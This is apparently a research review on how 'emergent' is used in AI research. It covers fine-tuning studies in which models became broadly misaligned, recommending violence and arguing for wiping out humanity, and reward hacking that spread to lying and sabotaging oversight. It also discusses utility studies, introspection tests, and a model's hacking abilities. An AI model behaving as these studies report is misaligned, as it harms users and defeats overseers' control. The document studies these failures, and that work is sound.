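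A group of agents, like a fluid, can have a reduced description even if the behaviour of its parts explains everything it does. In the opinion experiments, each agent follows the majority, and the equation for m is the large-scale theory that results. A further objection is that agents merely imitate what they see, so there is no new law at the level of the group. Imitation probably explains much of the spread of cheating, but that does not rule out such a law.

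There is no such theory yet for Vaid's networks. Vaid reports how often agents cheated but gives no equation for how cheating spreads. One could look for an equation by measuring how an agent responds to different numbers of cheating neighbours, then predicting each round's share of cheats in a new network from the share in the previous round. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with random links and 26% in tightly clustered ones, although the experiment had little statistical power to detect such a difference. If the difference is real, the equation would also need a variable for how the agents are connected.

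## The word "emergent" in alignment research since 2024

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Recent papers in the field have used "emergent" for harmful behaviour that spreads beyond the training examples, for stable preferences, and for a limited ability to report on internal states. None of these cases clearly meets Wei and colleagues' definition, which requires an ability that small models lack and large ones have. However, the first two each have at least a candidate macro variable.

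### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it recommended violence as a quick way to raise money and argued for wiping out humanity. "Emergent" here refers to how broadly the harmful behavior extended beyond insecure code.

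Fine-tuning on incorrect advice can produce the same effect as fine-tuning on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct answers did not become misaligned, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

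A version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as misaligned as the version that had, so the effect doesn't depend on undoing that training. Reinforcement learning also produced the effect when the grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suggest that training draws on something already present in the model.

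Wei and colleagues' definition would require the effect to depend on model size. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight public models on 13 datasets each and measured the increase in eight kinds of bad behaviour. They expressed each increase as a share of the largest possible one, so a rise from 20% to 60% counts as 0.5. The averages were:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average increase |
|---|---|---|
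| Gemma 3 | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 | 0.220 |
| Ministral 3 | 14 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3 | 32 | 0.197 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 | 0.306 |

Size explains little of this. One Gemma 3 model is three times the size of the other, but their results were nearly the same, and the largest model came well behind one with 14 billion parameters. The two extreme results need careful interpretation. Ministral 3 also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of general capability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lower competence. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method left much of it unchanged. Each combination was also trained only once. Even so, these results don't suggest an effect that appears above a certain scale.

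### A "toxic persona" as a macro variable

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many features, each a direction in activation space. They compared 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning and picked out 1,000 whose activity had increased. They then added each one to the model's activations and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly.

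The strongest feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity also distinguished every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

Researchers have proposed that a model learns to represent many kinds of character during pre-training, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers would then strengthen the malicious characters, because they make those answers more probable and so lower the loss. Because these characters also behave harmfully in other ways, the model's answers to unrelated questions would change too. Some reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

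The toxic persona feature can also give early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, the feature became substantially more active at 5% incorrect data, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score rose only when the incorrect share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

This feature is the closest thing to a macro variable in misalignment research. One number summarises a change spread across a large network and predicts whether the model will misbehave, and altering that number changes the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues selected the feature for its effect on misalignment, so the effect itself is unsurprising. The more impressive result is that the same feature works across models fine-tuned on very different data.

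But the feature does not give a closed description. Adding the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase its factual errors, whereas adding a feature related to sarcasm did. Different training sets also produced different patterns of misbehaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of these patterns. Looking at other features as well as the toxic persona would therefore give better predictions of a model's behaviour. A handful of features might be enough, but to establish that, researchers would need to check whether the rest of the network's activity improves the prediction.

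Domingues and colleagues found something similar using EMERGE, a benchmark of 3,202 test items that scores eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous content. They compared these scores with the usual measure, the share of misaligned answers to eight questions from Betley and colleagues. That measure correlated well with the average increase in bad behaviour (a rank correlation of 0.84), but left about 40% of the variation in the eight-behaviour profiles unexplained. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour.

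Insecure code, for example, produced an average score of 0.00 on the old questions across the eight models, although discrimination rose by 0.18. A single variable therefore can't describe the way in which a model is misaligned, though it may describe the degree.

### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine (the narrow solution) or about everything (the general solution), since both fit the training data. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and colleagues (2026) used measures of efficiency and stability and found the general solution much easier to reach. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (Hao and Andrews, 2026) summarises the same work as showing that the general solution consistently reaches a lower loss.

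This helps explain the spread. To limit what it learns to medical questions, a model has to distinguish them from other questions, and a training set that contains only medical questions does not train it to do so.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules, hoping to find one that taught the advice equally well but left the model better behaved elsewhere. They found no meaningful difference between the schedules. This is consistent with Soligo and colleagues' result but adds only a little to it, because changing the schedule introduces nothing new that would favor limiting the behavior to financial advice.

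They also found that fine-tuning on good examples can cause some misalignment. When they trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, the most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted answers caused some too. Wang and colleagues likewise saw mild misalignment in models that had become slightly incoherent after fine-tuning on harmless text written by people. A study of emergent misalignment therefore needs a comparison model trained on good answers to the same questions. Domingues and colleagues had one for 12 of their 13 datasets, and these comparison models showed almost no increase in bad behaviour.

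How far misalignment spreads also seems to depend on how well the model knew the task before fine-tuning. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) fine-tuned a model on bad answers from one domain at a time, using an artificial dataset with five domains. Misalignment spread further from tasks the model had previously learned well.

### Predicting which questions get harmful answers

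In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation from the training data. Before fine-tuning each model, they gave it 822 questions from a public chatbot site and measured how far its activations on each question were from its average activations on the training questions.

After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data got more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 means that harmfulness always falls as distance grows. Before fine-tuning, it averaged −0.07. Li and colleagues reported results from the best layer for each model and plotted averages for groups of up to 20 questions, so the correlation for individual questions at a layer chosen in advance would probably be weaker.

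The form of the training data also made a large difference. Li and colleagues rewrote advice as computer code, and code as advice, without changing the content. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average as the advice versions. This fits their account, because advice looks more like the test questions.

They also challenge the idea that misalignment has a single direction. In one model, the directions they extracted after training on medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but the medical and insecure-code directions were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the medical model cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction instead raised it to 15.3%. This is good evidence against a universal direction, but it doesn't refute Wang and colleagues, who found their features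 in a different model using a different method.

Li and colleagues' case against personas is weaker. When they instructed models to be evil, harmfulness was on average almost unrelated to distance from the training data. They conclude that emergent misalignment is not a complete switch to an evil persona. But the results differed greatly between models. In one of the four, Olmo, the correlation was −0.66 with the evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning. The two accounts are also compatible, since a question's distance from the training data could determine how strongly it activates the persona.

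Another of their experiments bears on whether distance is a good macro variable. They added random tokens to the end of a question, which hardly changes its meaning. A successful reduced description should not depend on such details, but the added tokens greatly changed how harmful the answers were, and distance did not predict the changes. A direction fitted to the harmfulness scores did better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75. But those scores came from the fine-tuned models, so researchers could not have used this direction to predict harmfulness before training.

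### Is the change sudden?

Some researchers have described the onset of misalignment as a phase transition. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes work by Turner and colleagues in which models learned directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. It also reports that Arnold and Lörch found an early-warning signal, a peak in the size of the training updates well before the behaviour changed.

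Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, could not confirm these signs. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice, and tracked its answers and the parameters they were training. The parameters changed direction abruptly around step 200 of the first phase, but this did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers and did not recur in later phases. They also saw no clear early-warning peak.

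Rao and colleagues did reproduce emergent misalignment, so their title is stronger than their results. The mirage was mainly the model's quick recovery from it. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to reverse the misalignment and even protect the model from further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the quick recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model again. Wang and colleagues had also reported a quick recovery, after fewer than 200 correct examples. Rao and colleagues' result is a reason to check superficial features of the data before concluding that misalignment is shallow.

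As with test scores, a cutoff can make the onset of misalignment look more abrupt than it is. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if another language model rated its alignment below 30 out of 100. Average ratings worsened gradually as the training loss fell in most of Zhang and colleagues' experiments. The evidence for a general phase transition is therefore weak, although some training setups may have one.

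### Misalignment from reward hacking

Betley and colleagues used a dataset of bad answers, but Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that a flawed reward can also cause misalignment, in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (reinforcement learning). According to Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Claude's cheating on a coding task generalised to lying and sabotage. This cheating spread to other kinds of behaviour within a single model, unlike the cheating that agents copy from one another.

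"Emergent" again refers to breadth, and "natural" means that nobody had to write examples of the wider misbehaviour. But developers still choose the tasks and the grading that rewards the cheating.

In a related experiment by Wang and colleagues, a model that had learned to cheat on real programming problems scored 0% on their main test of misalignment but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Whether this counts as broad misalignment therefore depends on the test. The toxic persona feature also became more active, which suggests that it responds to more than the behaviour the researchers used to find it.

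Neither result meets Wei and colleagues' definition, because the spread of bad behaviour from one task to another does not show how smaller models behave. A rise in one feature is some evidence of a shared internal cause, but it does not meet the complexity-science definition because there is no rule for predicting how much lying or sabotage will follow from a given amount of cheating.

### Emergent values

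In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and had 23 models choose between them two at a time.

One test measured how often a model's preferences formed a cycle, in which it preferred x to y, y to z, and z to x. The three pairwise choices among three outcomes can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so a model choosing at random would produce cycles 25% of the time. The rate was below 1% in the largest models.

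Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a spread, σ. The probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the gap between the averages equals the combined spread, the model chooses x 84% of the time. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the formula replaces 124,750 probabilities with 1,000 numbers. The formula predicted choices more accurately for more capable models.

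Mazeika and colleagues call this structure "emergent" because it arises with scale and nobody explicitly programmed it. The formula's accuracy increased steadily, which fits Wei and colleagues' definition poorly, because one can extrapolate from small models if they already show the trend.

The case is stronger under the complexity-science definition. The utilities are a reduced description, and simple probes could also predict them from the models' activations. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

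However, the description is only partly closed. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the options in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always picked the first option would therefore appear indifferent, although anyone who knew the order could predict every answer. Averaging is a reasonable way to measure preferences, but it leaves out the order of the options, which can affect the model's answer. The utilities also don't predict many of the choices models make on open-ended questions.

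Consistency doesn't show where the preferences came from. Mazeika and colleagues write that models "may spontaneously develop utilities" that do not purely mirror their training data. Yet they found that more capable models had more similar preferences, and suggested that overlapping pre-training data probably explained this. People rank many outcomes fairly consistently in what they write, and a better model of that text could reproduce the ranking more faithfully. Mazeika and colleagues also changed a model's utilities by training it to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly.

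Some of the preferences were troubling regardless of their origin. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, although its answer to a direct question might contradict this.

### Emergent introspection

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models can detect changes to their own activations. Lindsey recorded the activation pattern produced by a word such as "bread" and added it to a model's activations during an unrelated conversation. In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that this might happen and asked whether it noticed an injected thought.

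At the best layer and strength of injection, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the change and named the concept in about 20% of trials. It had to report the change before mentioning the concept, so that it could not infer the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. When the prompt asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it showed signs of introspection in just 2 of 50 trials.

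Nobody had trained the models on injected concepts, so Lindsey thinks the mechanism must have developed for another purpose. "Emergent" therefore means roughly that the ability is a by-product. The results do not clearly show an emergent ability in Wei and colleagues' sense. The two most capable models did best, but success was not strongly related to capability among the others, and the models also differed in their training. Models that had only been through pre-training showed no net ability.

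In a later paper, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues found that detection was strongest when models responded as the assistant character developers train them to play. They concluded that training after pre-training largely brings out the ability.

The complexity-science definition would require a variable that summarises the model's state and predicts its reports. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment in large public models. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they could not reliably identify the concept. A general signal for unusual activity might be such a variable, but this result alone doesn't identify one.

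### Is "emergent" a harmless synonym for "unintended"?

All four cases fit Bommasani and colleagues' broad definition of emergent behaviour as implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed. On this view, "emergent" is just a convenient label for the difference between what developers trained a model to do and what it learned. A conference abstract for *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* similarly describes models generalising "in ways that surprise humans".

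This defence works fairly well for emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues stated in the subtitle of their original paper that narrow fine-tuning can produce broadly misaligned models, so the word "emergent" did not hide the cause. The word also describes a real gap between the training examples and the resulting behaviour. Domingues and colleagues cite work in which training on unusual aesthetic preferences led to broad misalignment, although none of the individual examples was harmful. The effect also depends on the model, since the same 13 datasets had a large effect on Ministral 3 and almost none on Qwen3.8.

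The criticism that "emergent" suggests spontaneity is stronger when the word is applied to values. A newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, where several of the researchers work, contrasted "emergent utility functions" with mere reflections of bias in the training data (AI Safety Newsletter's *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*). The blog post *Value laden: are LLMs developing their own moral code* (2025) took the research to mean that values "emerge spontaneously". One post can't show how most readers understood the research, but its idea also appears in the paper. Finding a consistent set of preferences does not rule out training data as their source.

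Calling misalignment "emergent" can also suggest that it appears abruptly, which "unintended" would not. Ciaperoni and colleagues discuss emergent abilities and emergent misalignment together as examples of behaviour that changes abruptly, but the experiments on misalignment don't support that as a general description.

The word "unintended" also makes it more natural to ask which part of the training produced the behaviour. Betley and colleagues put the answer in the title of their later version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, published in *Nature* in January 2026.

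## The argument that dangerous abilities could appear without warning

Emergent abilities matter to safety researchers and policymakers mainly because of an argument that runs as follows:

1. Some abilities appear abruptly as developers scale models up.
2. Nobody can predict these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.
3. Dangerous abilities may be among them.
4. A developer may therefore build a dangerous model without warning.
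5. Developers and governments should therefore take precautions before they have evidence that a particular model is dangerous.

Ganguli and colleagues made the first three claims in 2022. Besides addition and MMLU, they cited a series of Google models that write short programs. The success rate rose from 6% to 13% between the models with 68 billion and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size. They warned that harmful abilities might also be missing from small models and hard to anticipate in large ones. They argued that scaling laws make the problem worse, because predictable loss makes a larger model a fairly safe investment, so developers keep building models whose specific abilities they can't foresee.

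Wei and colleagues made similar claims and briefly discussed "emergent risks", which include behaviours that might exist only in future models, such as inadvertent deception.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used the argument to support precautions in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with contributors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They describe an "Unexpected Capabilities Problem", in which dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and go undetected, both during development and after release. They think regulators should assume that the next generation of leading models could be dangerous enough to regulate. One option they discuss is to regulate any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, which would have cost roughly $100 million. Before training starts, a regulator can find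 out how much computation a developer plans to use, but not what the model will be able to do.

### Does the word support the premises?

Neither of the two main definitions of emergence implies that abilities appear abruptly. CSET illustrates this for Wei and colleagues' definition with professional basketball players, who have abilities they lacked at age five but acquired them through many small improvements. The claim that abilities appear abruptly therefore needs separate evidence. There is some evidence for it, since Berti and colleagues conclude that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not all.

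Wei and colleagues write that emergent abilities can't be predicted by simply extrapolating from smaller models, which follows from their definition. If every small model scores no better than chance, extending the line of their scores gives no sign of a later rise. But small models may still contain useful information, and forecasters have had some success with other measurements, such as rare correct answers and results after fine-tuning.

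Emergence in the complexity-science sense would not refute the claim about extrapolation. A reduced description of one model would not necessarily show what a model ten times larger could do, just as knowing the board state represented in Othello-GPT does not show what other games a larger network could learn.

Neither definition says anything about which abilities are dangerous. To support the third premise, one needs a reason to think that dangerous abilities resemble those that have jumped. Anderljung and colleagues' examples include helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon and carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks. Such projects have many steps, and a failure at any of them can ruin the whole attempt. If the steps are independent and nobody can retry one, the chances of completing the project are:

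| Chance that each step succeeds | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 33% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 82% | 61% |

Steady improvement in each step therefore takes a 20-step project from almost certain failure to probable success. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same arithmetic to explain jumps under exact-match scoring and cast doubt on emergent abilities, but here it is a reason to expect a dangerous ability to appear quickly. The effect would be weaker in practice, because an attacker can often repeat a failed step or get help from a person.

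Dangers can also grow steadily. Wei and colleagues note that larger models memorise more of their training data, which could expose private information. They add that such risks matter whether or not they count as emergent.

### What "without warning" could mean

A developer could fail to predict before training what a model will be able to do, or could discover after release an ability that its tests missed. Only the first kind of surprise depends on predicting from smaller models.

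A model's abilities can surprise people after release for several reasons unrelated to sudden jumps in ability. Ganguli and colleagues point out that people can give a language model almost any input, so an ability may stay unknown until someone asks for it. The game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-playing, but players found they could get it to discuss any topic. Ganguli and colleagues also asked language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, to show how far a model's uses can go beyond what its developer intended. They think nobody should use a language model for this purpose.

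Anderljung and colleagues similarly argue that a general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to test them all. They also list ways of improving a model after release, such as fine-tuning it, connecting it to a search engine or using another model to look for better prompts.

Good tests also take time to develop. CSET describes an experiment by the RAND Corporation in which teams spent hundreds of hours planning biological attacks, some with access to a language model and some without. The models did not seem to help. Researchers needed almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and carry out such trials. CSET adds that evaluations can generally show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

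These points support the argument's fourth step even if no ability appears abruptly with scale. Anderljung and colleagues' case for regulation is stronger than the five-step version suggests, because it does not rest on sudden jumps alone.

### From surprise to precaution

The last step also needs a premise about costs and benefits. Suppose a safety check costs $10 million and might prevent a harm costing $10 billion. The check is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of that harm by more than 0.1 percentage points. Uncertainty about a model's abilities can justify such a check, but not every precaution regardless of expense.

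Nobody can reliably withdraw a model once people have copied it, and Anderljung and colleagues rightly give this as a reason not to wait for evidence of danger. In 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week users had posted its parameters on several websites. Thieves could also copy a model before its developer releases it.

They also acknowledge that regulation could slow useful innovation, concentrate power in a few licensed companies or give governments powers that they might abuse. Any legal definition of a potentially dangerous model would probably also cover some harmless ones. The argument therefore supports some precautions before there is evidence about a particular model, but does not show which ones.

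### "Emergent, therefore unpredictable in principle"

This inference is mistaken because a failure to predict something does not show that it is impossible to predict. Strong emergence does imply that prediction is impossible, but CSET says that it does not apply to deep learning. A trained network is a program that runs on ordinary computers, so someone with its parameters and enough computing power can work out its output for any input.

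Bedau's weak emergence covers behaviour that one can derive only by simulation, so it would support the inference if it applied to a language model's abilities. The equivalent of a full simulation would be to train the model and test it. If there were no shortcut, a developer could not learn what a model can do without first building it, which would be a serious practical problem. Nobody has shown that there is no shortcut for the abilities that matter, and the successful forecasts so far suggest that there are shortcuts for some of them.

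Wei and colleagues hoped that a better understanding of emergence would allow researchers to predict future abilities, and did not claim that emergent abilities are permanently unpredictable. Anderljung and colleagues likewise want developers to run experiments on small models before training large ones, advice that would make no sense if prediction were impossible in principle.

### "A mirage, therefore no surprises"

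Even if a smoother metric removes a jump, developers may not see new abilities coming. A smooth curve is useful for forecasting only if someone has chosen the right metric, measured it in smaller models and worked out how it relates to the outcome that matters.

CSET points out that Schaeffer and colleagues devised their alternative metrics after other researchers had discovered the jumps. Choosing a metric beforehand is harder. For example, Anderljung and colleagues ask whether a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is closer to being right if it is numerically near the correct answer, or if it is far off because of a single mistake, such as multiplying instead of dividing. Forecasts would differ depending on the choice.

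Knowing the right metric may still not be enough to predict a dangerous ability. A forecaster might correctly predict that a model will complete 95% of individual steps. As the table above shows, the model would then have a 77% chance of finishing a five-step project and an 8% chance of finishing a 50-step one. For a task such as planning a biological attack, people may disagree about what the steps are and how many there are. CSET doubts that anyone could easily find a continuous measure that predicts when a model would give significant help with such a plan.

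Schaeffer and colleagues' result is still relevant to safety. If a dangerous ability depends on skills that improve smoothly, researchers have a reason to look for those skills and measure them, because the measurements could help them forecast the ability. But they have to actually make the forecast for it to protect anyone.

### What the argument needs

The conclusion about precautions requires only that developers cannot reliably foresee every dangerous ability of their next model, that some of those abilities could cause severe harm, and that some precautions are worth taking. It does not require abilities to be emergent in either sense.

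The first of these requirements is a claim about what developers can do in practice, so the relevant evidence is the record of forecasts, which is mixed. CSET reports, for example, that forecasters in 2021 greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tests in 2022, but that their predictions for 2023 were much more accurate. The dispute over metrics can't settle the claim, because whether a change is smooth or abrupt doesn't determine whether people can predict it. The complexity-science definition can't settle it either, because it concerns whether a system has a simpler description, not whether anyone has used one to forecast a new model's abilities.

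### Emergence in the press

In April 2023, the American television programme *60 Minutes* told viewers that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". The transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*, describes these "emergent properties" as the most mysterious issue in AI. The programme's example was a Google model that had supposedly adapted on its own to Bengali, a language "it was not trained to know".

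This was false. BuzzFeed News identified the model as PaLM and reported a correction by Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team. According to Google's paper, 0.026% of PaLM's training data was in Bengali. Even that small share would come to 130 million tokens in a training set of 500 billion.

Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. It claimed that nobody had trained the model to translate Bengali or answer questions in it, and that the model "learned these emergent capabilities on its own". The programme had turned this claim about the training objective into one about the training data. Google's claim is more defensible, but it uses "emergent" in the broad sense of not explicitly trained. It doesn't show that the ability was absent in smaller models, that it appeared suddenly or that the model had taught itself a language.

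The linguist Emily Bender told BuzzFeed News that talk of mysterious emergent properties makes it harder to create appropriate regulation. Anderljung and colleagues, by contrast, use unexpected capabilities as a reason for regulation. Saying that a system taught itself a skill shifts attention away from the responsibility of the company that chose its training data, but saying that a company does not know what its product can do gives a reason to require more of the company.

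### Emergence in policy

The US House Science Committee made the opposite mistake. According to CSET, it wrote that Wei and colleagues' paper had been "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis" in the mirage paper. This overstates the result, because changing the metric removed only some of the jumps. Even if it had removed all of them, the other causes of surprise would remain.

Researchers also sometimes present the dispute as if it were about safety. In *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, Steele and Katz (2026) summarise Ganguli and colleagues' warning that dangerous capabilities might appear suddenly, then introduce Schaeffer and colleagues' result with the word "Conversely". They draw this contrast only in passing, in a review of earlier work, and do not conclude that the warning was wrong. But a reader could easily take Schaeffer and colleagues'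 result as an answer to the warning.

One can check whether a text depends on the word "emergent" by deleting it and seeing what evidence is left. The *60 Minutes* claim fails this test because only a mistake about the training data remains. *Frontier AI Regulation* mostly passes. It relies partly on the disputed evidence, since it reproduces one of Wei and colleagues' graphs and refers to "dangerous, emergent capabilities" in explaining its definition of frontier AI. But it also includes an appendix responding to Schaeffer and colleagues, and its points about untested uses and later improvements do not depend on that dispute.

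International policy documents tend to base their warnings on people's limited knowledge of AI models more than on sudden jumps in ability. The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed in 2023, attributes some risks to capabilities that people do not fully understand and therefore find hard to predict. The introductory text of the EU AI Act recognises that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists unpredictable new capabilities among the reasons AI risks are hard to manage. These statements could all be true even if the choice of metric produced every sudden jump in test scores.

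### A case from 2026: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to a few partners, to use in defending software. Whether Anthropic expected the model to be this good at hacking is a useful test of the argument.

The company's documents suggest that it expected a strong model but not necessarily one this skilled at hacking. In the model's system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic wrote that early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities. For the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version widely, in case the model damaged the company's own systems. According to the card, testing showed a "striking leap in cyber capabilities", including the ability to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating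 systems and web browsers without human help.

The system card also reports that the model's overall gains were above the previous trend. Late in the process, Anthropic discovered oversights in its evaluations that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a later report from Anthropic, describes the model's skill at building exploits as a "step-change". An exploit is a method of using a software flaw to do something unauthorised. No public benchmark was hard enough to measure this skill when Anthropic released the model, which suggests that few people had prepared for a model this capable.

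Two harder benchmarks followed within weeks. ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in Chrome. Mythos Preview exploited 21 of them to run arbitrary code, and no other model did this for any of them under the same conditions. ExploitGym has 898 tasks. Mythos Preview solved 157 by exploiting the intended flaw, compared with 15 for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

Another of Anthropic's tests looks more like the continuation of a trend. It measures how much money a model could steal in simulated attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency. The total had been doubling every 1.1 months in models before Claude Opus 4.5, and has doubled every 0.7 months since. Anthropic had said it expected growth to level off eventually, but growth sped up instead. However, the latest version of the test has only 12 contracts, so one or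 two valuable ones can greatly change the total.

Outside assessments also found that the model was ahead of an existing trend. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which has tracked such skills since 2023, called the model "a step up" when performance was already improving rapidly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and put the model about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On that trend, this level of skill would have arrived in about November 2026 instead of April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also ahead of the trend, by two or three months.

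The size of the leap depends on the skill. Epoch AI found clear evidence of a large advance in building exploits, but not in finding flaws. The number of serious flaws that organisations reported rose sharply after Mythos Preview's release, but they were also spending much more on looking for them. In curl, a widely used program that people had already checked heavily with other AI tools, the model found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing its model as a breakthrough, so the independent evidence about exploits is important.

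The kind of ability was therefore foreseeable, but it came sooner and was stronger than the trend suggested. The case supports the premise that developers can fail to predict a dangerous ability precisely, but not the stronger claim that such an ability must arrive without warning. Anthropic saw general signs during training and found the specific danger before wider release. A company that tested less carefully might have released the model before finding the danger.

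It is less clear that the ability was emergent. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that the skill "emerged" from general improvements in programming, reasoning and autonomy. This fits the broad sense of the word. As with the scores on ARC-AGI-3, a comparison with earlier models can't show an emergent ability in Wei and colleagues' sense, because the models may differ in training as well as size. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, thinks the model's abilities are roughly to be expected given its greater size and the time that had passed, and that the real change was that developers could again make models much larger. None of these accounts includes macro variables that would make this emergence in the complexity-science sense.

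ExploitBench also shows that a smoother metric may come too late to give a warning. It gives partial credit for 16 capabilities that lead up to a complete attack, and Opus 4.6 had already made some progress on them. A forecaster could have treated that progress as an early sign of danger, but the benchmark appeared only after Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to its partners.

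## What a stricter definition would change in practice

Under a stricter definition, anyone who called an ability emergent would have to report details that most such claims now leave out. Riedl and Rosas list 14 items for claims about synergy. The central ones are the parts of the system, the target that the parts carry information about, the time step, and a null model, which is a version of the data with the supposed effect removed. Authors should also repeat the analysis with other choices of parts, target and time step, and with a second definition of redundancy.

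Riedl and Rosas also rank evidence in five ascending levels. Researchers first detect an effect, then locate it in particular parts, show that it is causal, control it, and finally use it to make predictions.

### An invented claim

Suppose a company announces that its team of five AI agents has an emergent ability to repair software, because the team fixes 60% of the bugs in a test and a single agent fixes 30%. Presumably, the parts are the agents and the target is whether a bug gets fixed. The announcement gives no time step, so readers can't tell whether the claim is about what happens from one message to the next or over a whole task.

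The most important omission is a null model, which here would be five agents that never communicate. They would still make five attempts at each bug. If each attempt succeeded independently 30% of the time, and the company could recognise a correct repair, they would fix about 83% of the bugs (1 − 0.7⁵). The team would then be doing worse than its members working separately. Real attempts are not independent, because some bugs are hard for every agent, so the company would have to run five separate agents to measure the actual baseline.

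This claim has not reached the first rung of the ladder. To detect synergy, the company could compare its agents' records with shuffled versions that keep each agent's behaviour but break the connection between agents. It could then look for the agents responsible, block messages between randomly chosen pairs, change the agents' roles to raise or lower the synergy, and forecast how a new team will perform.

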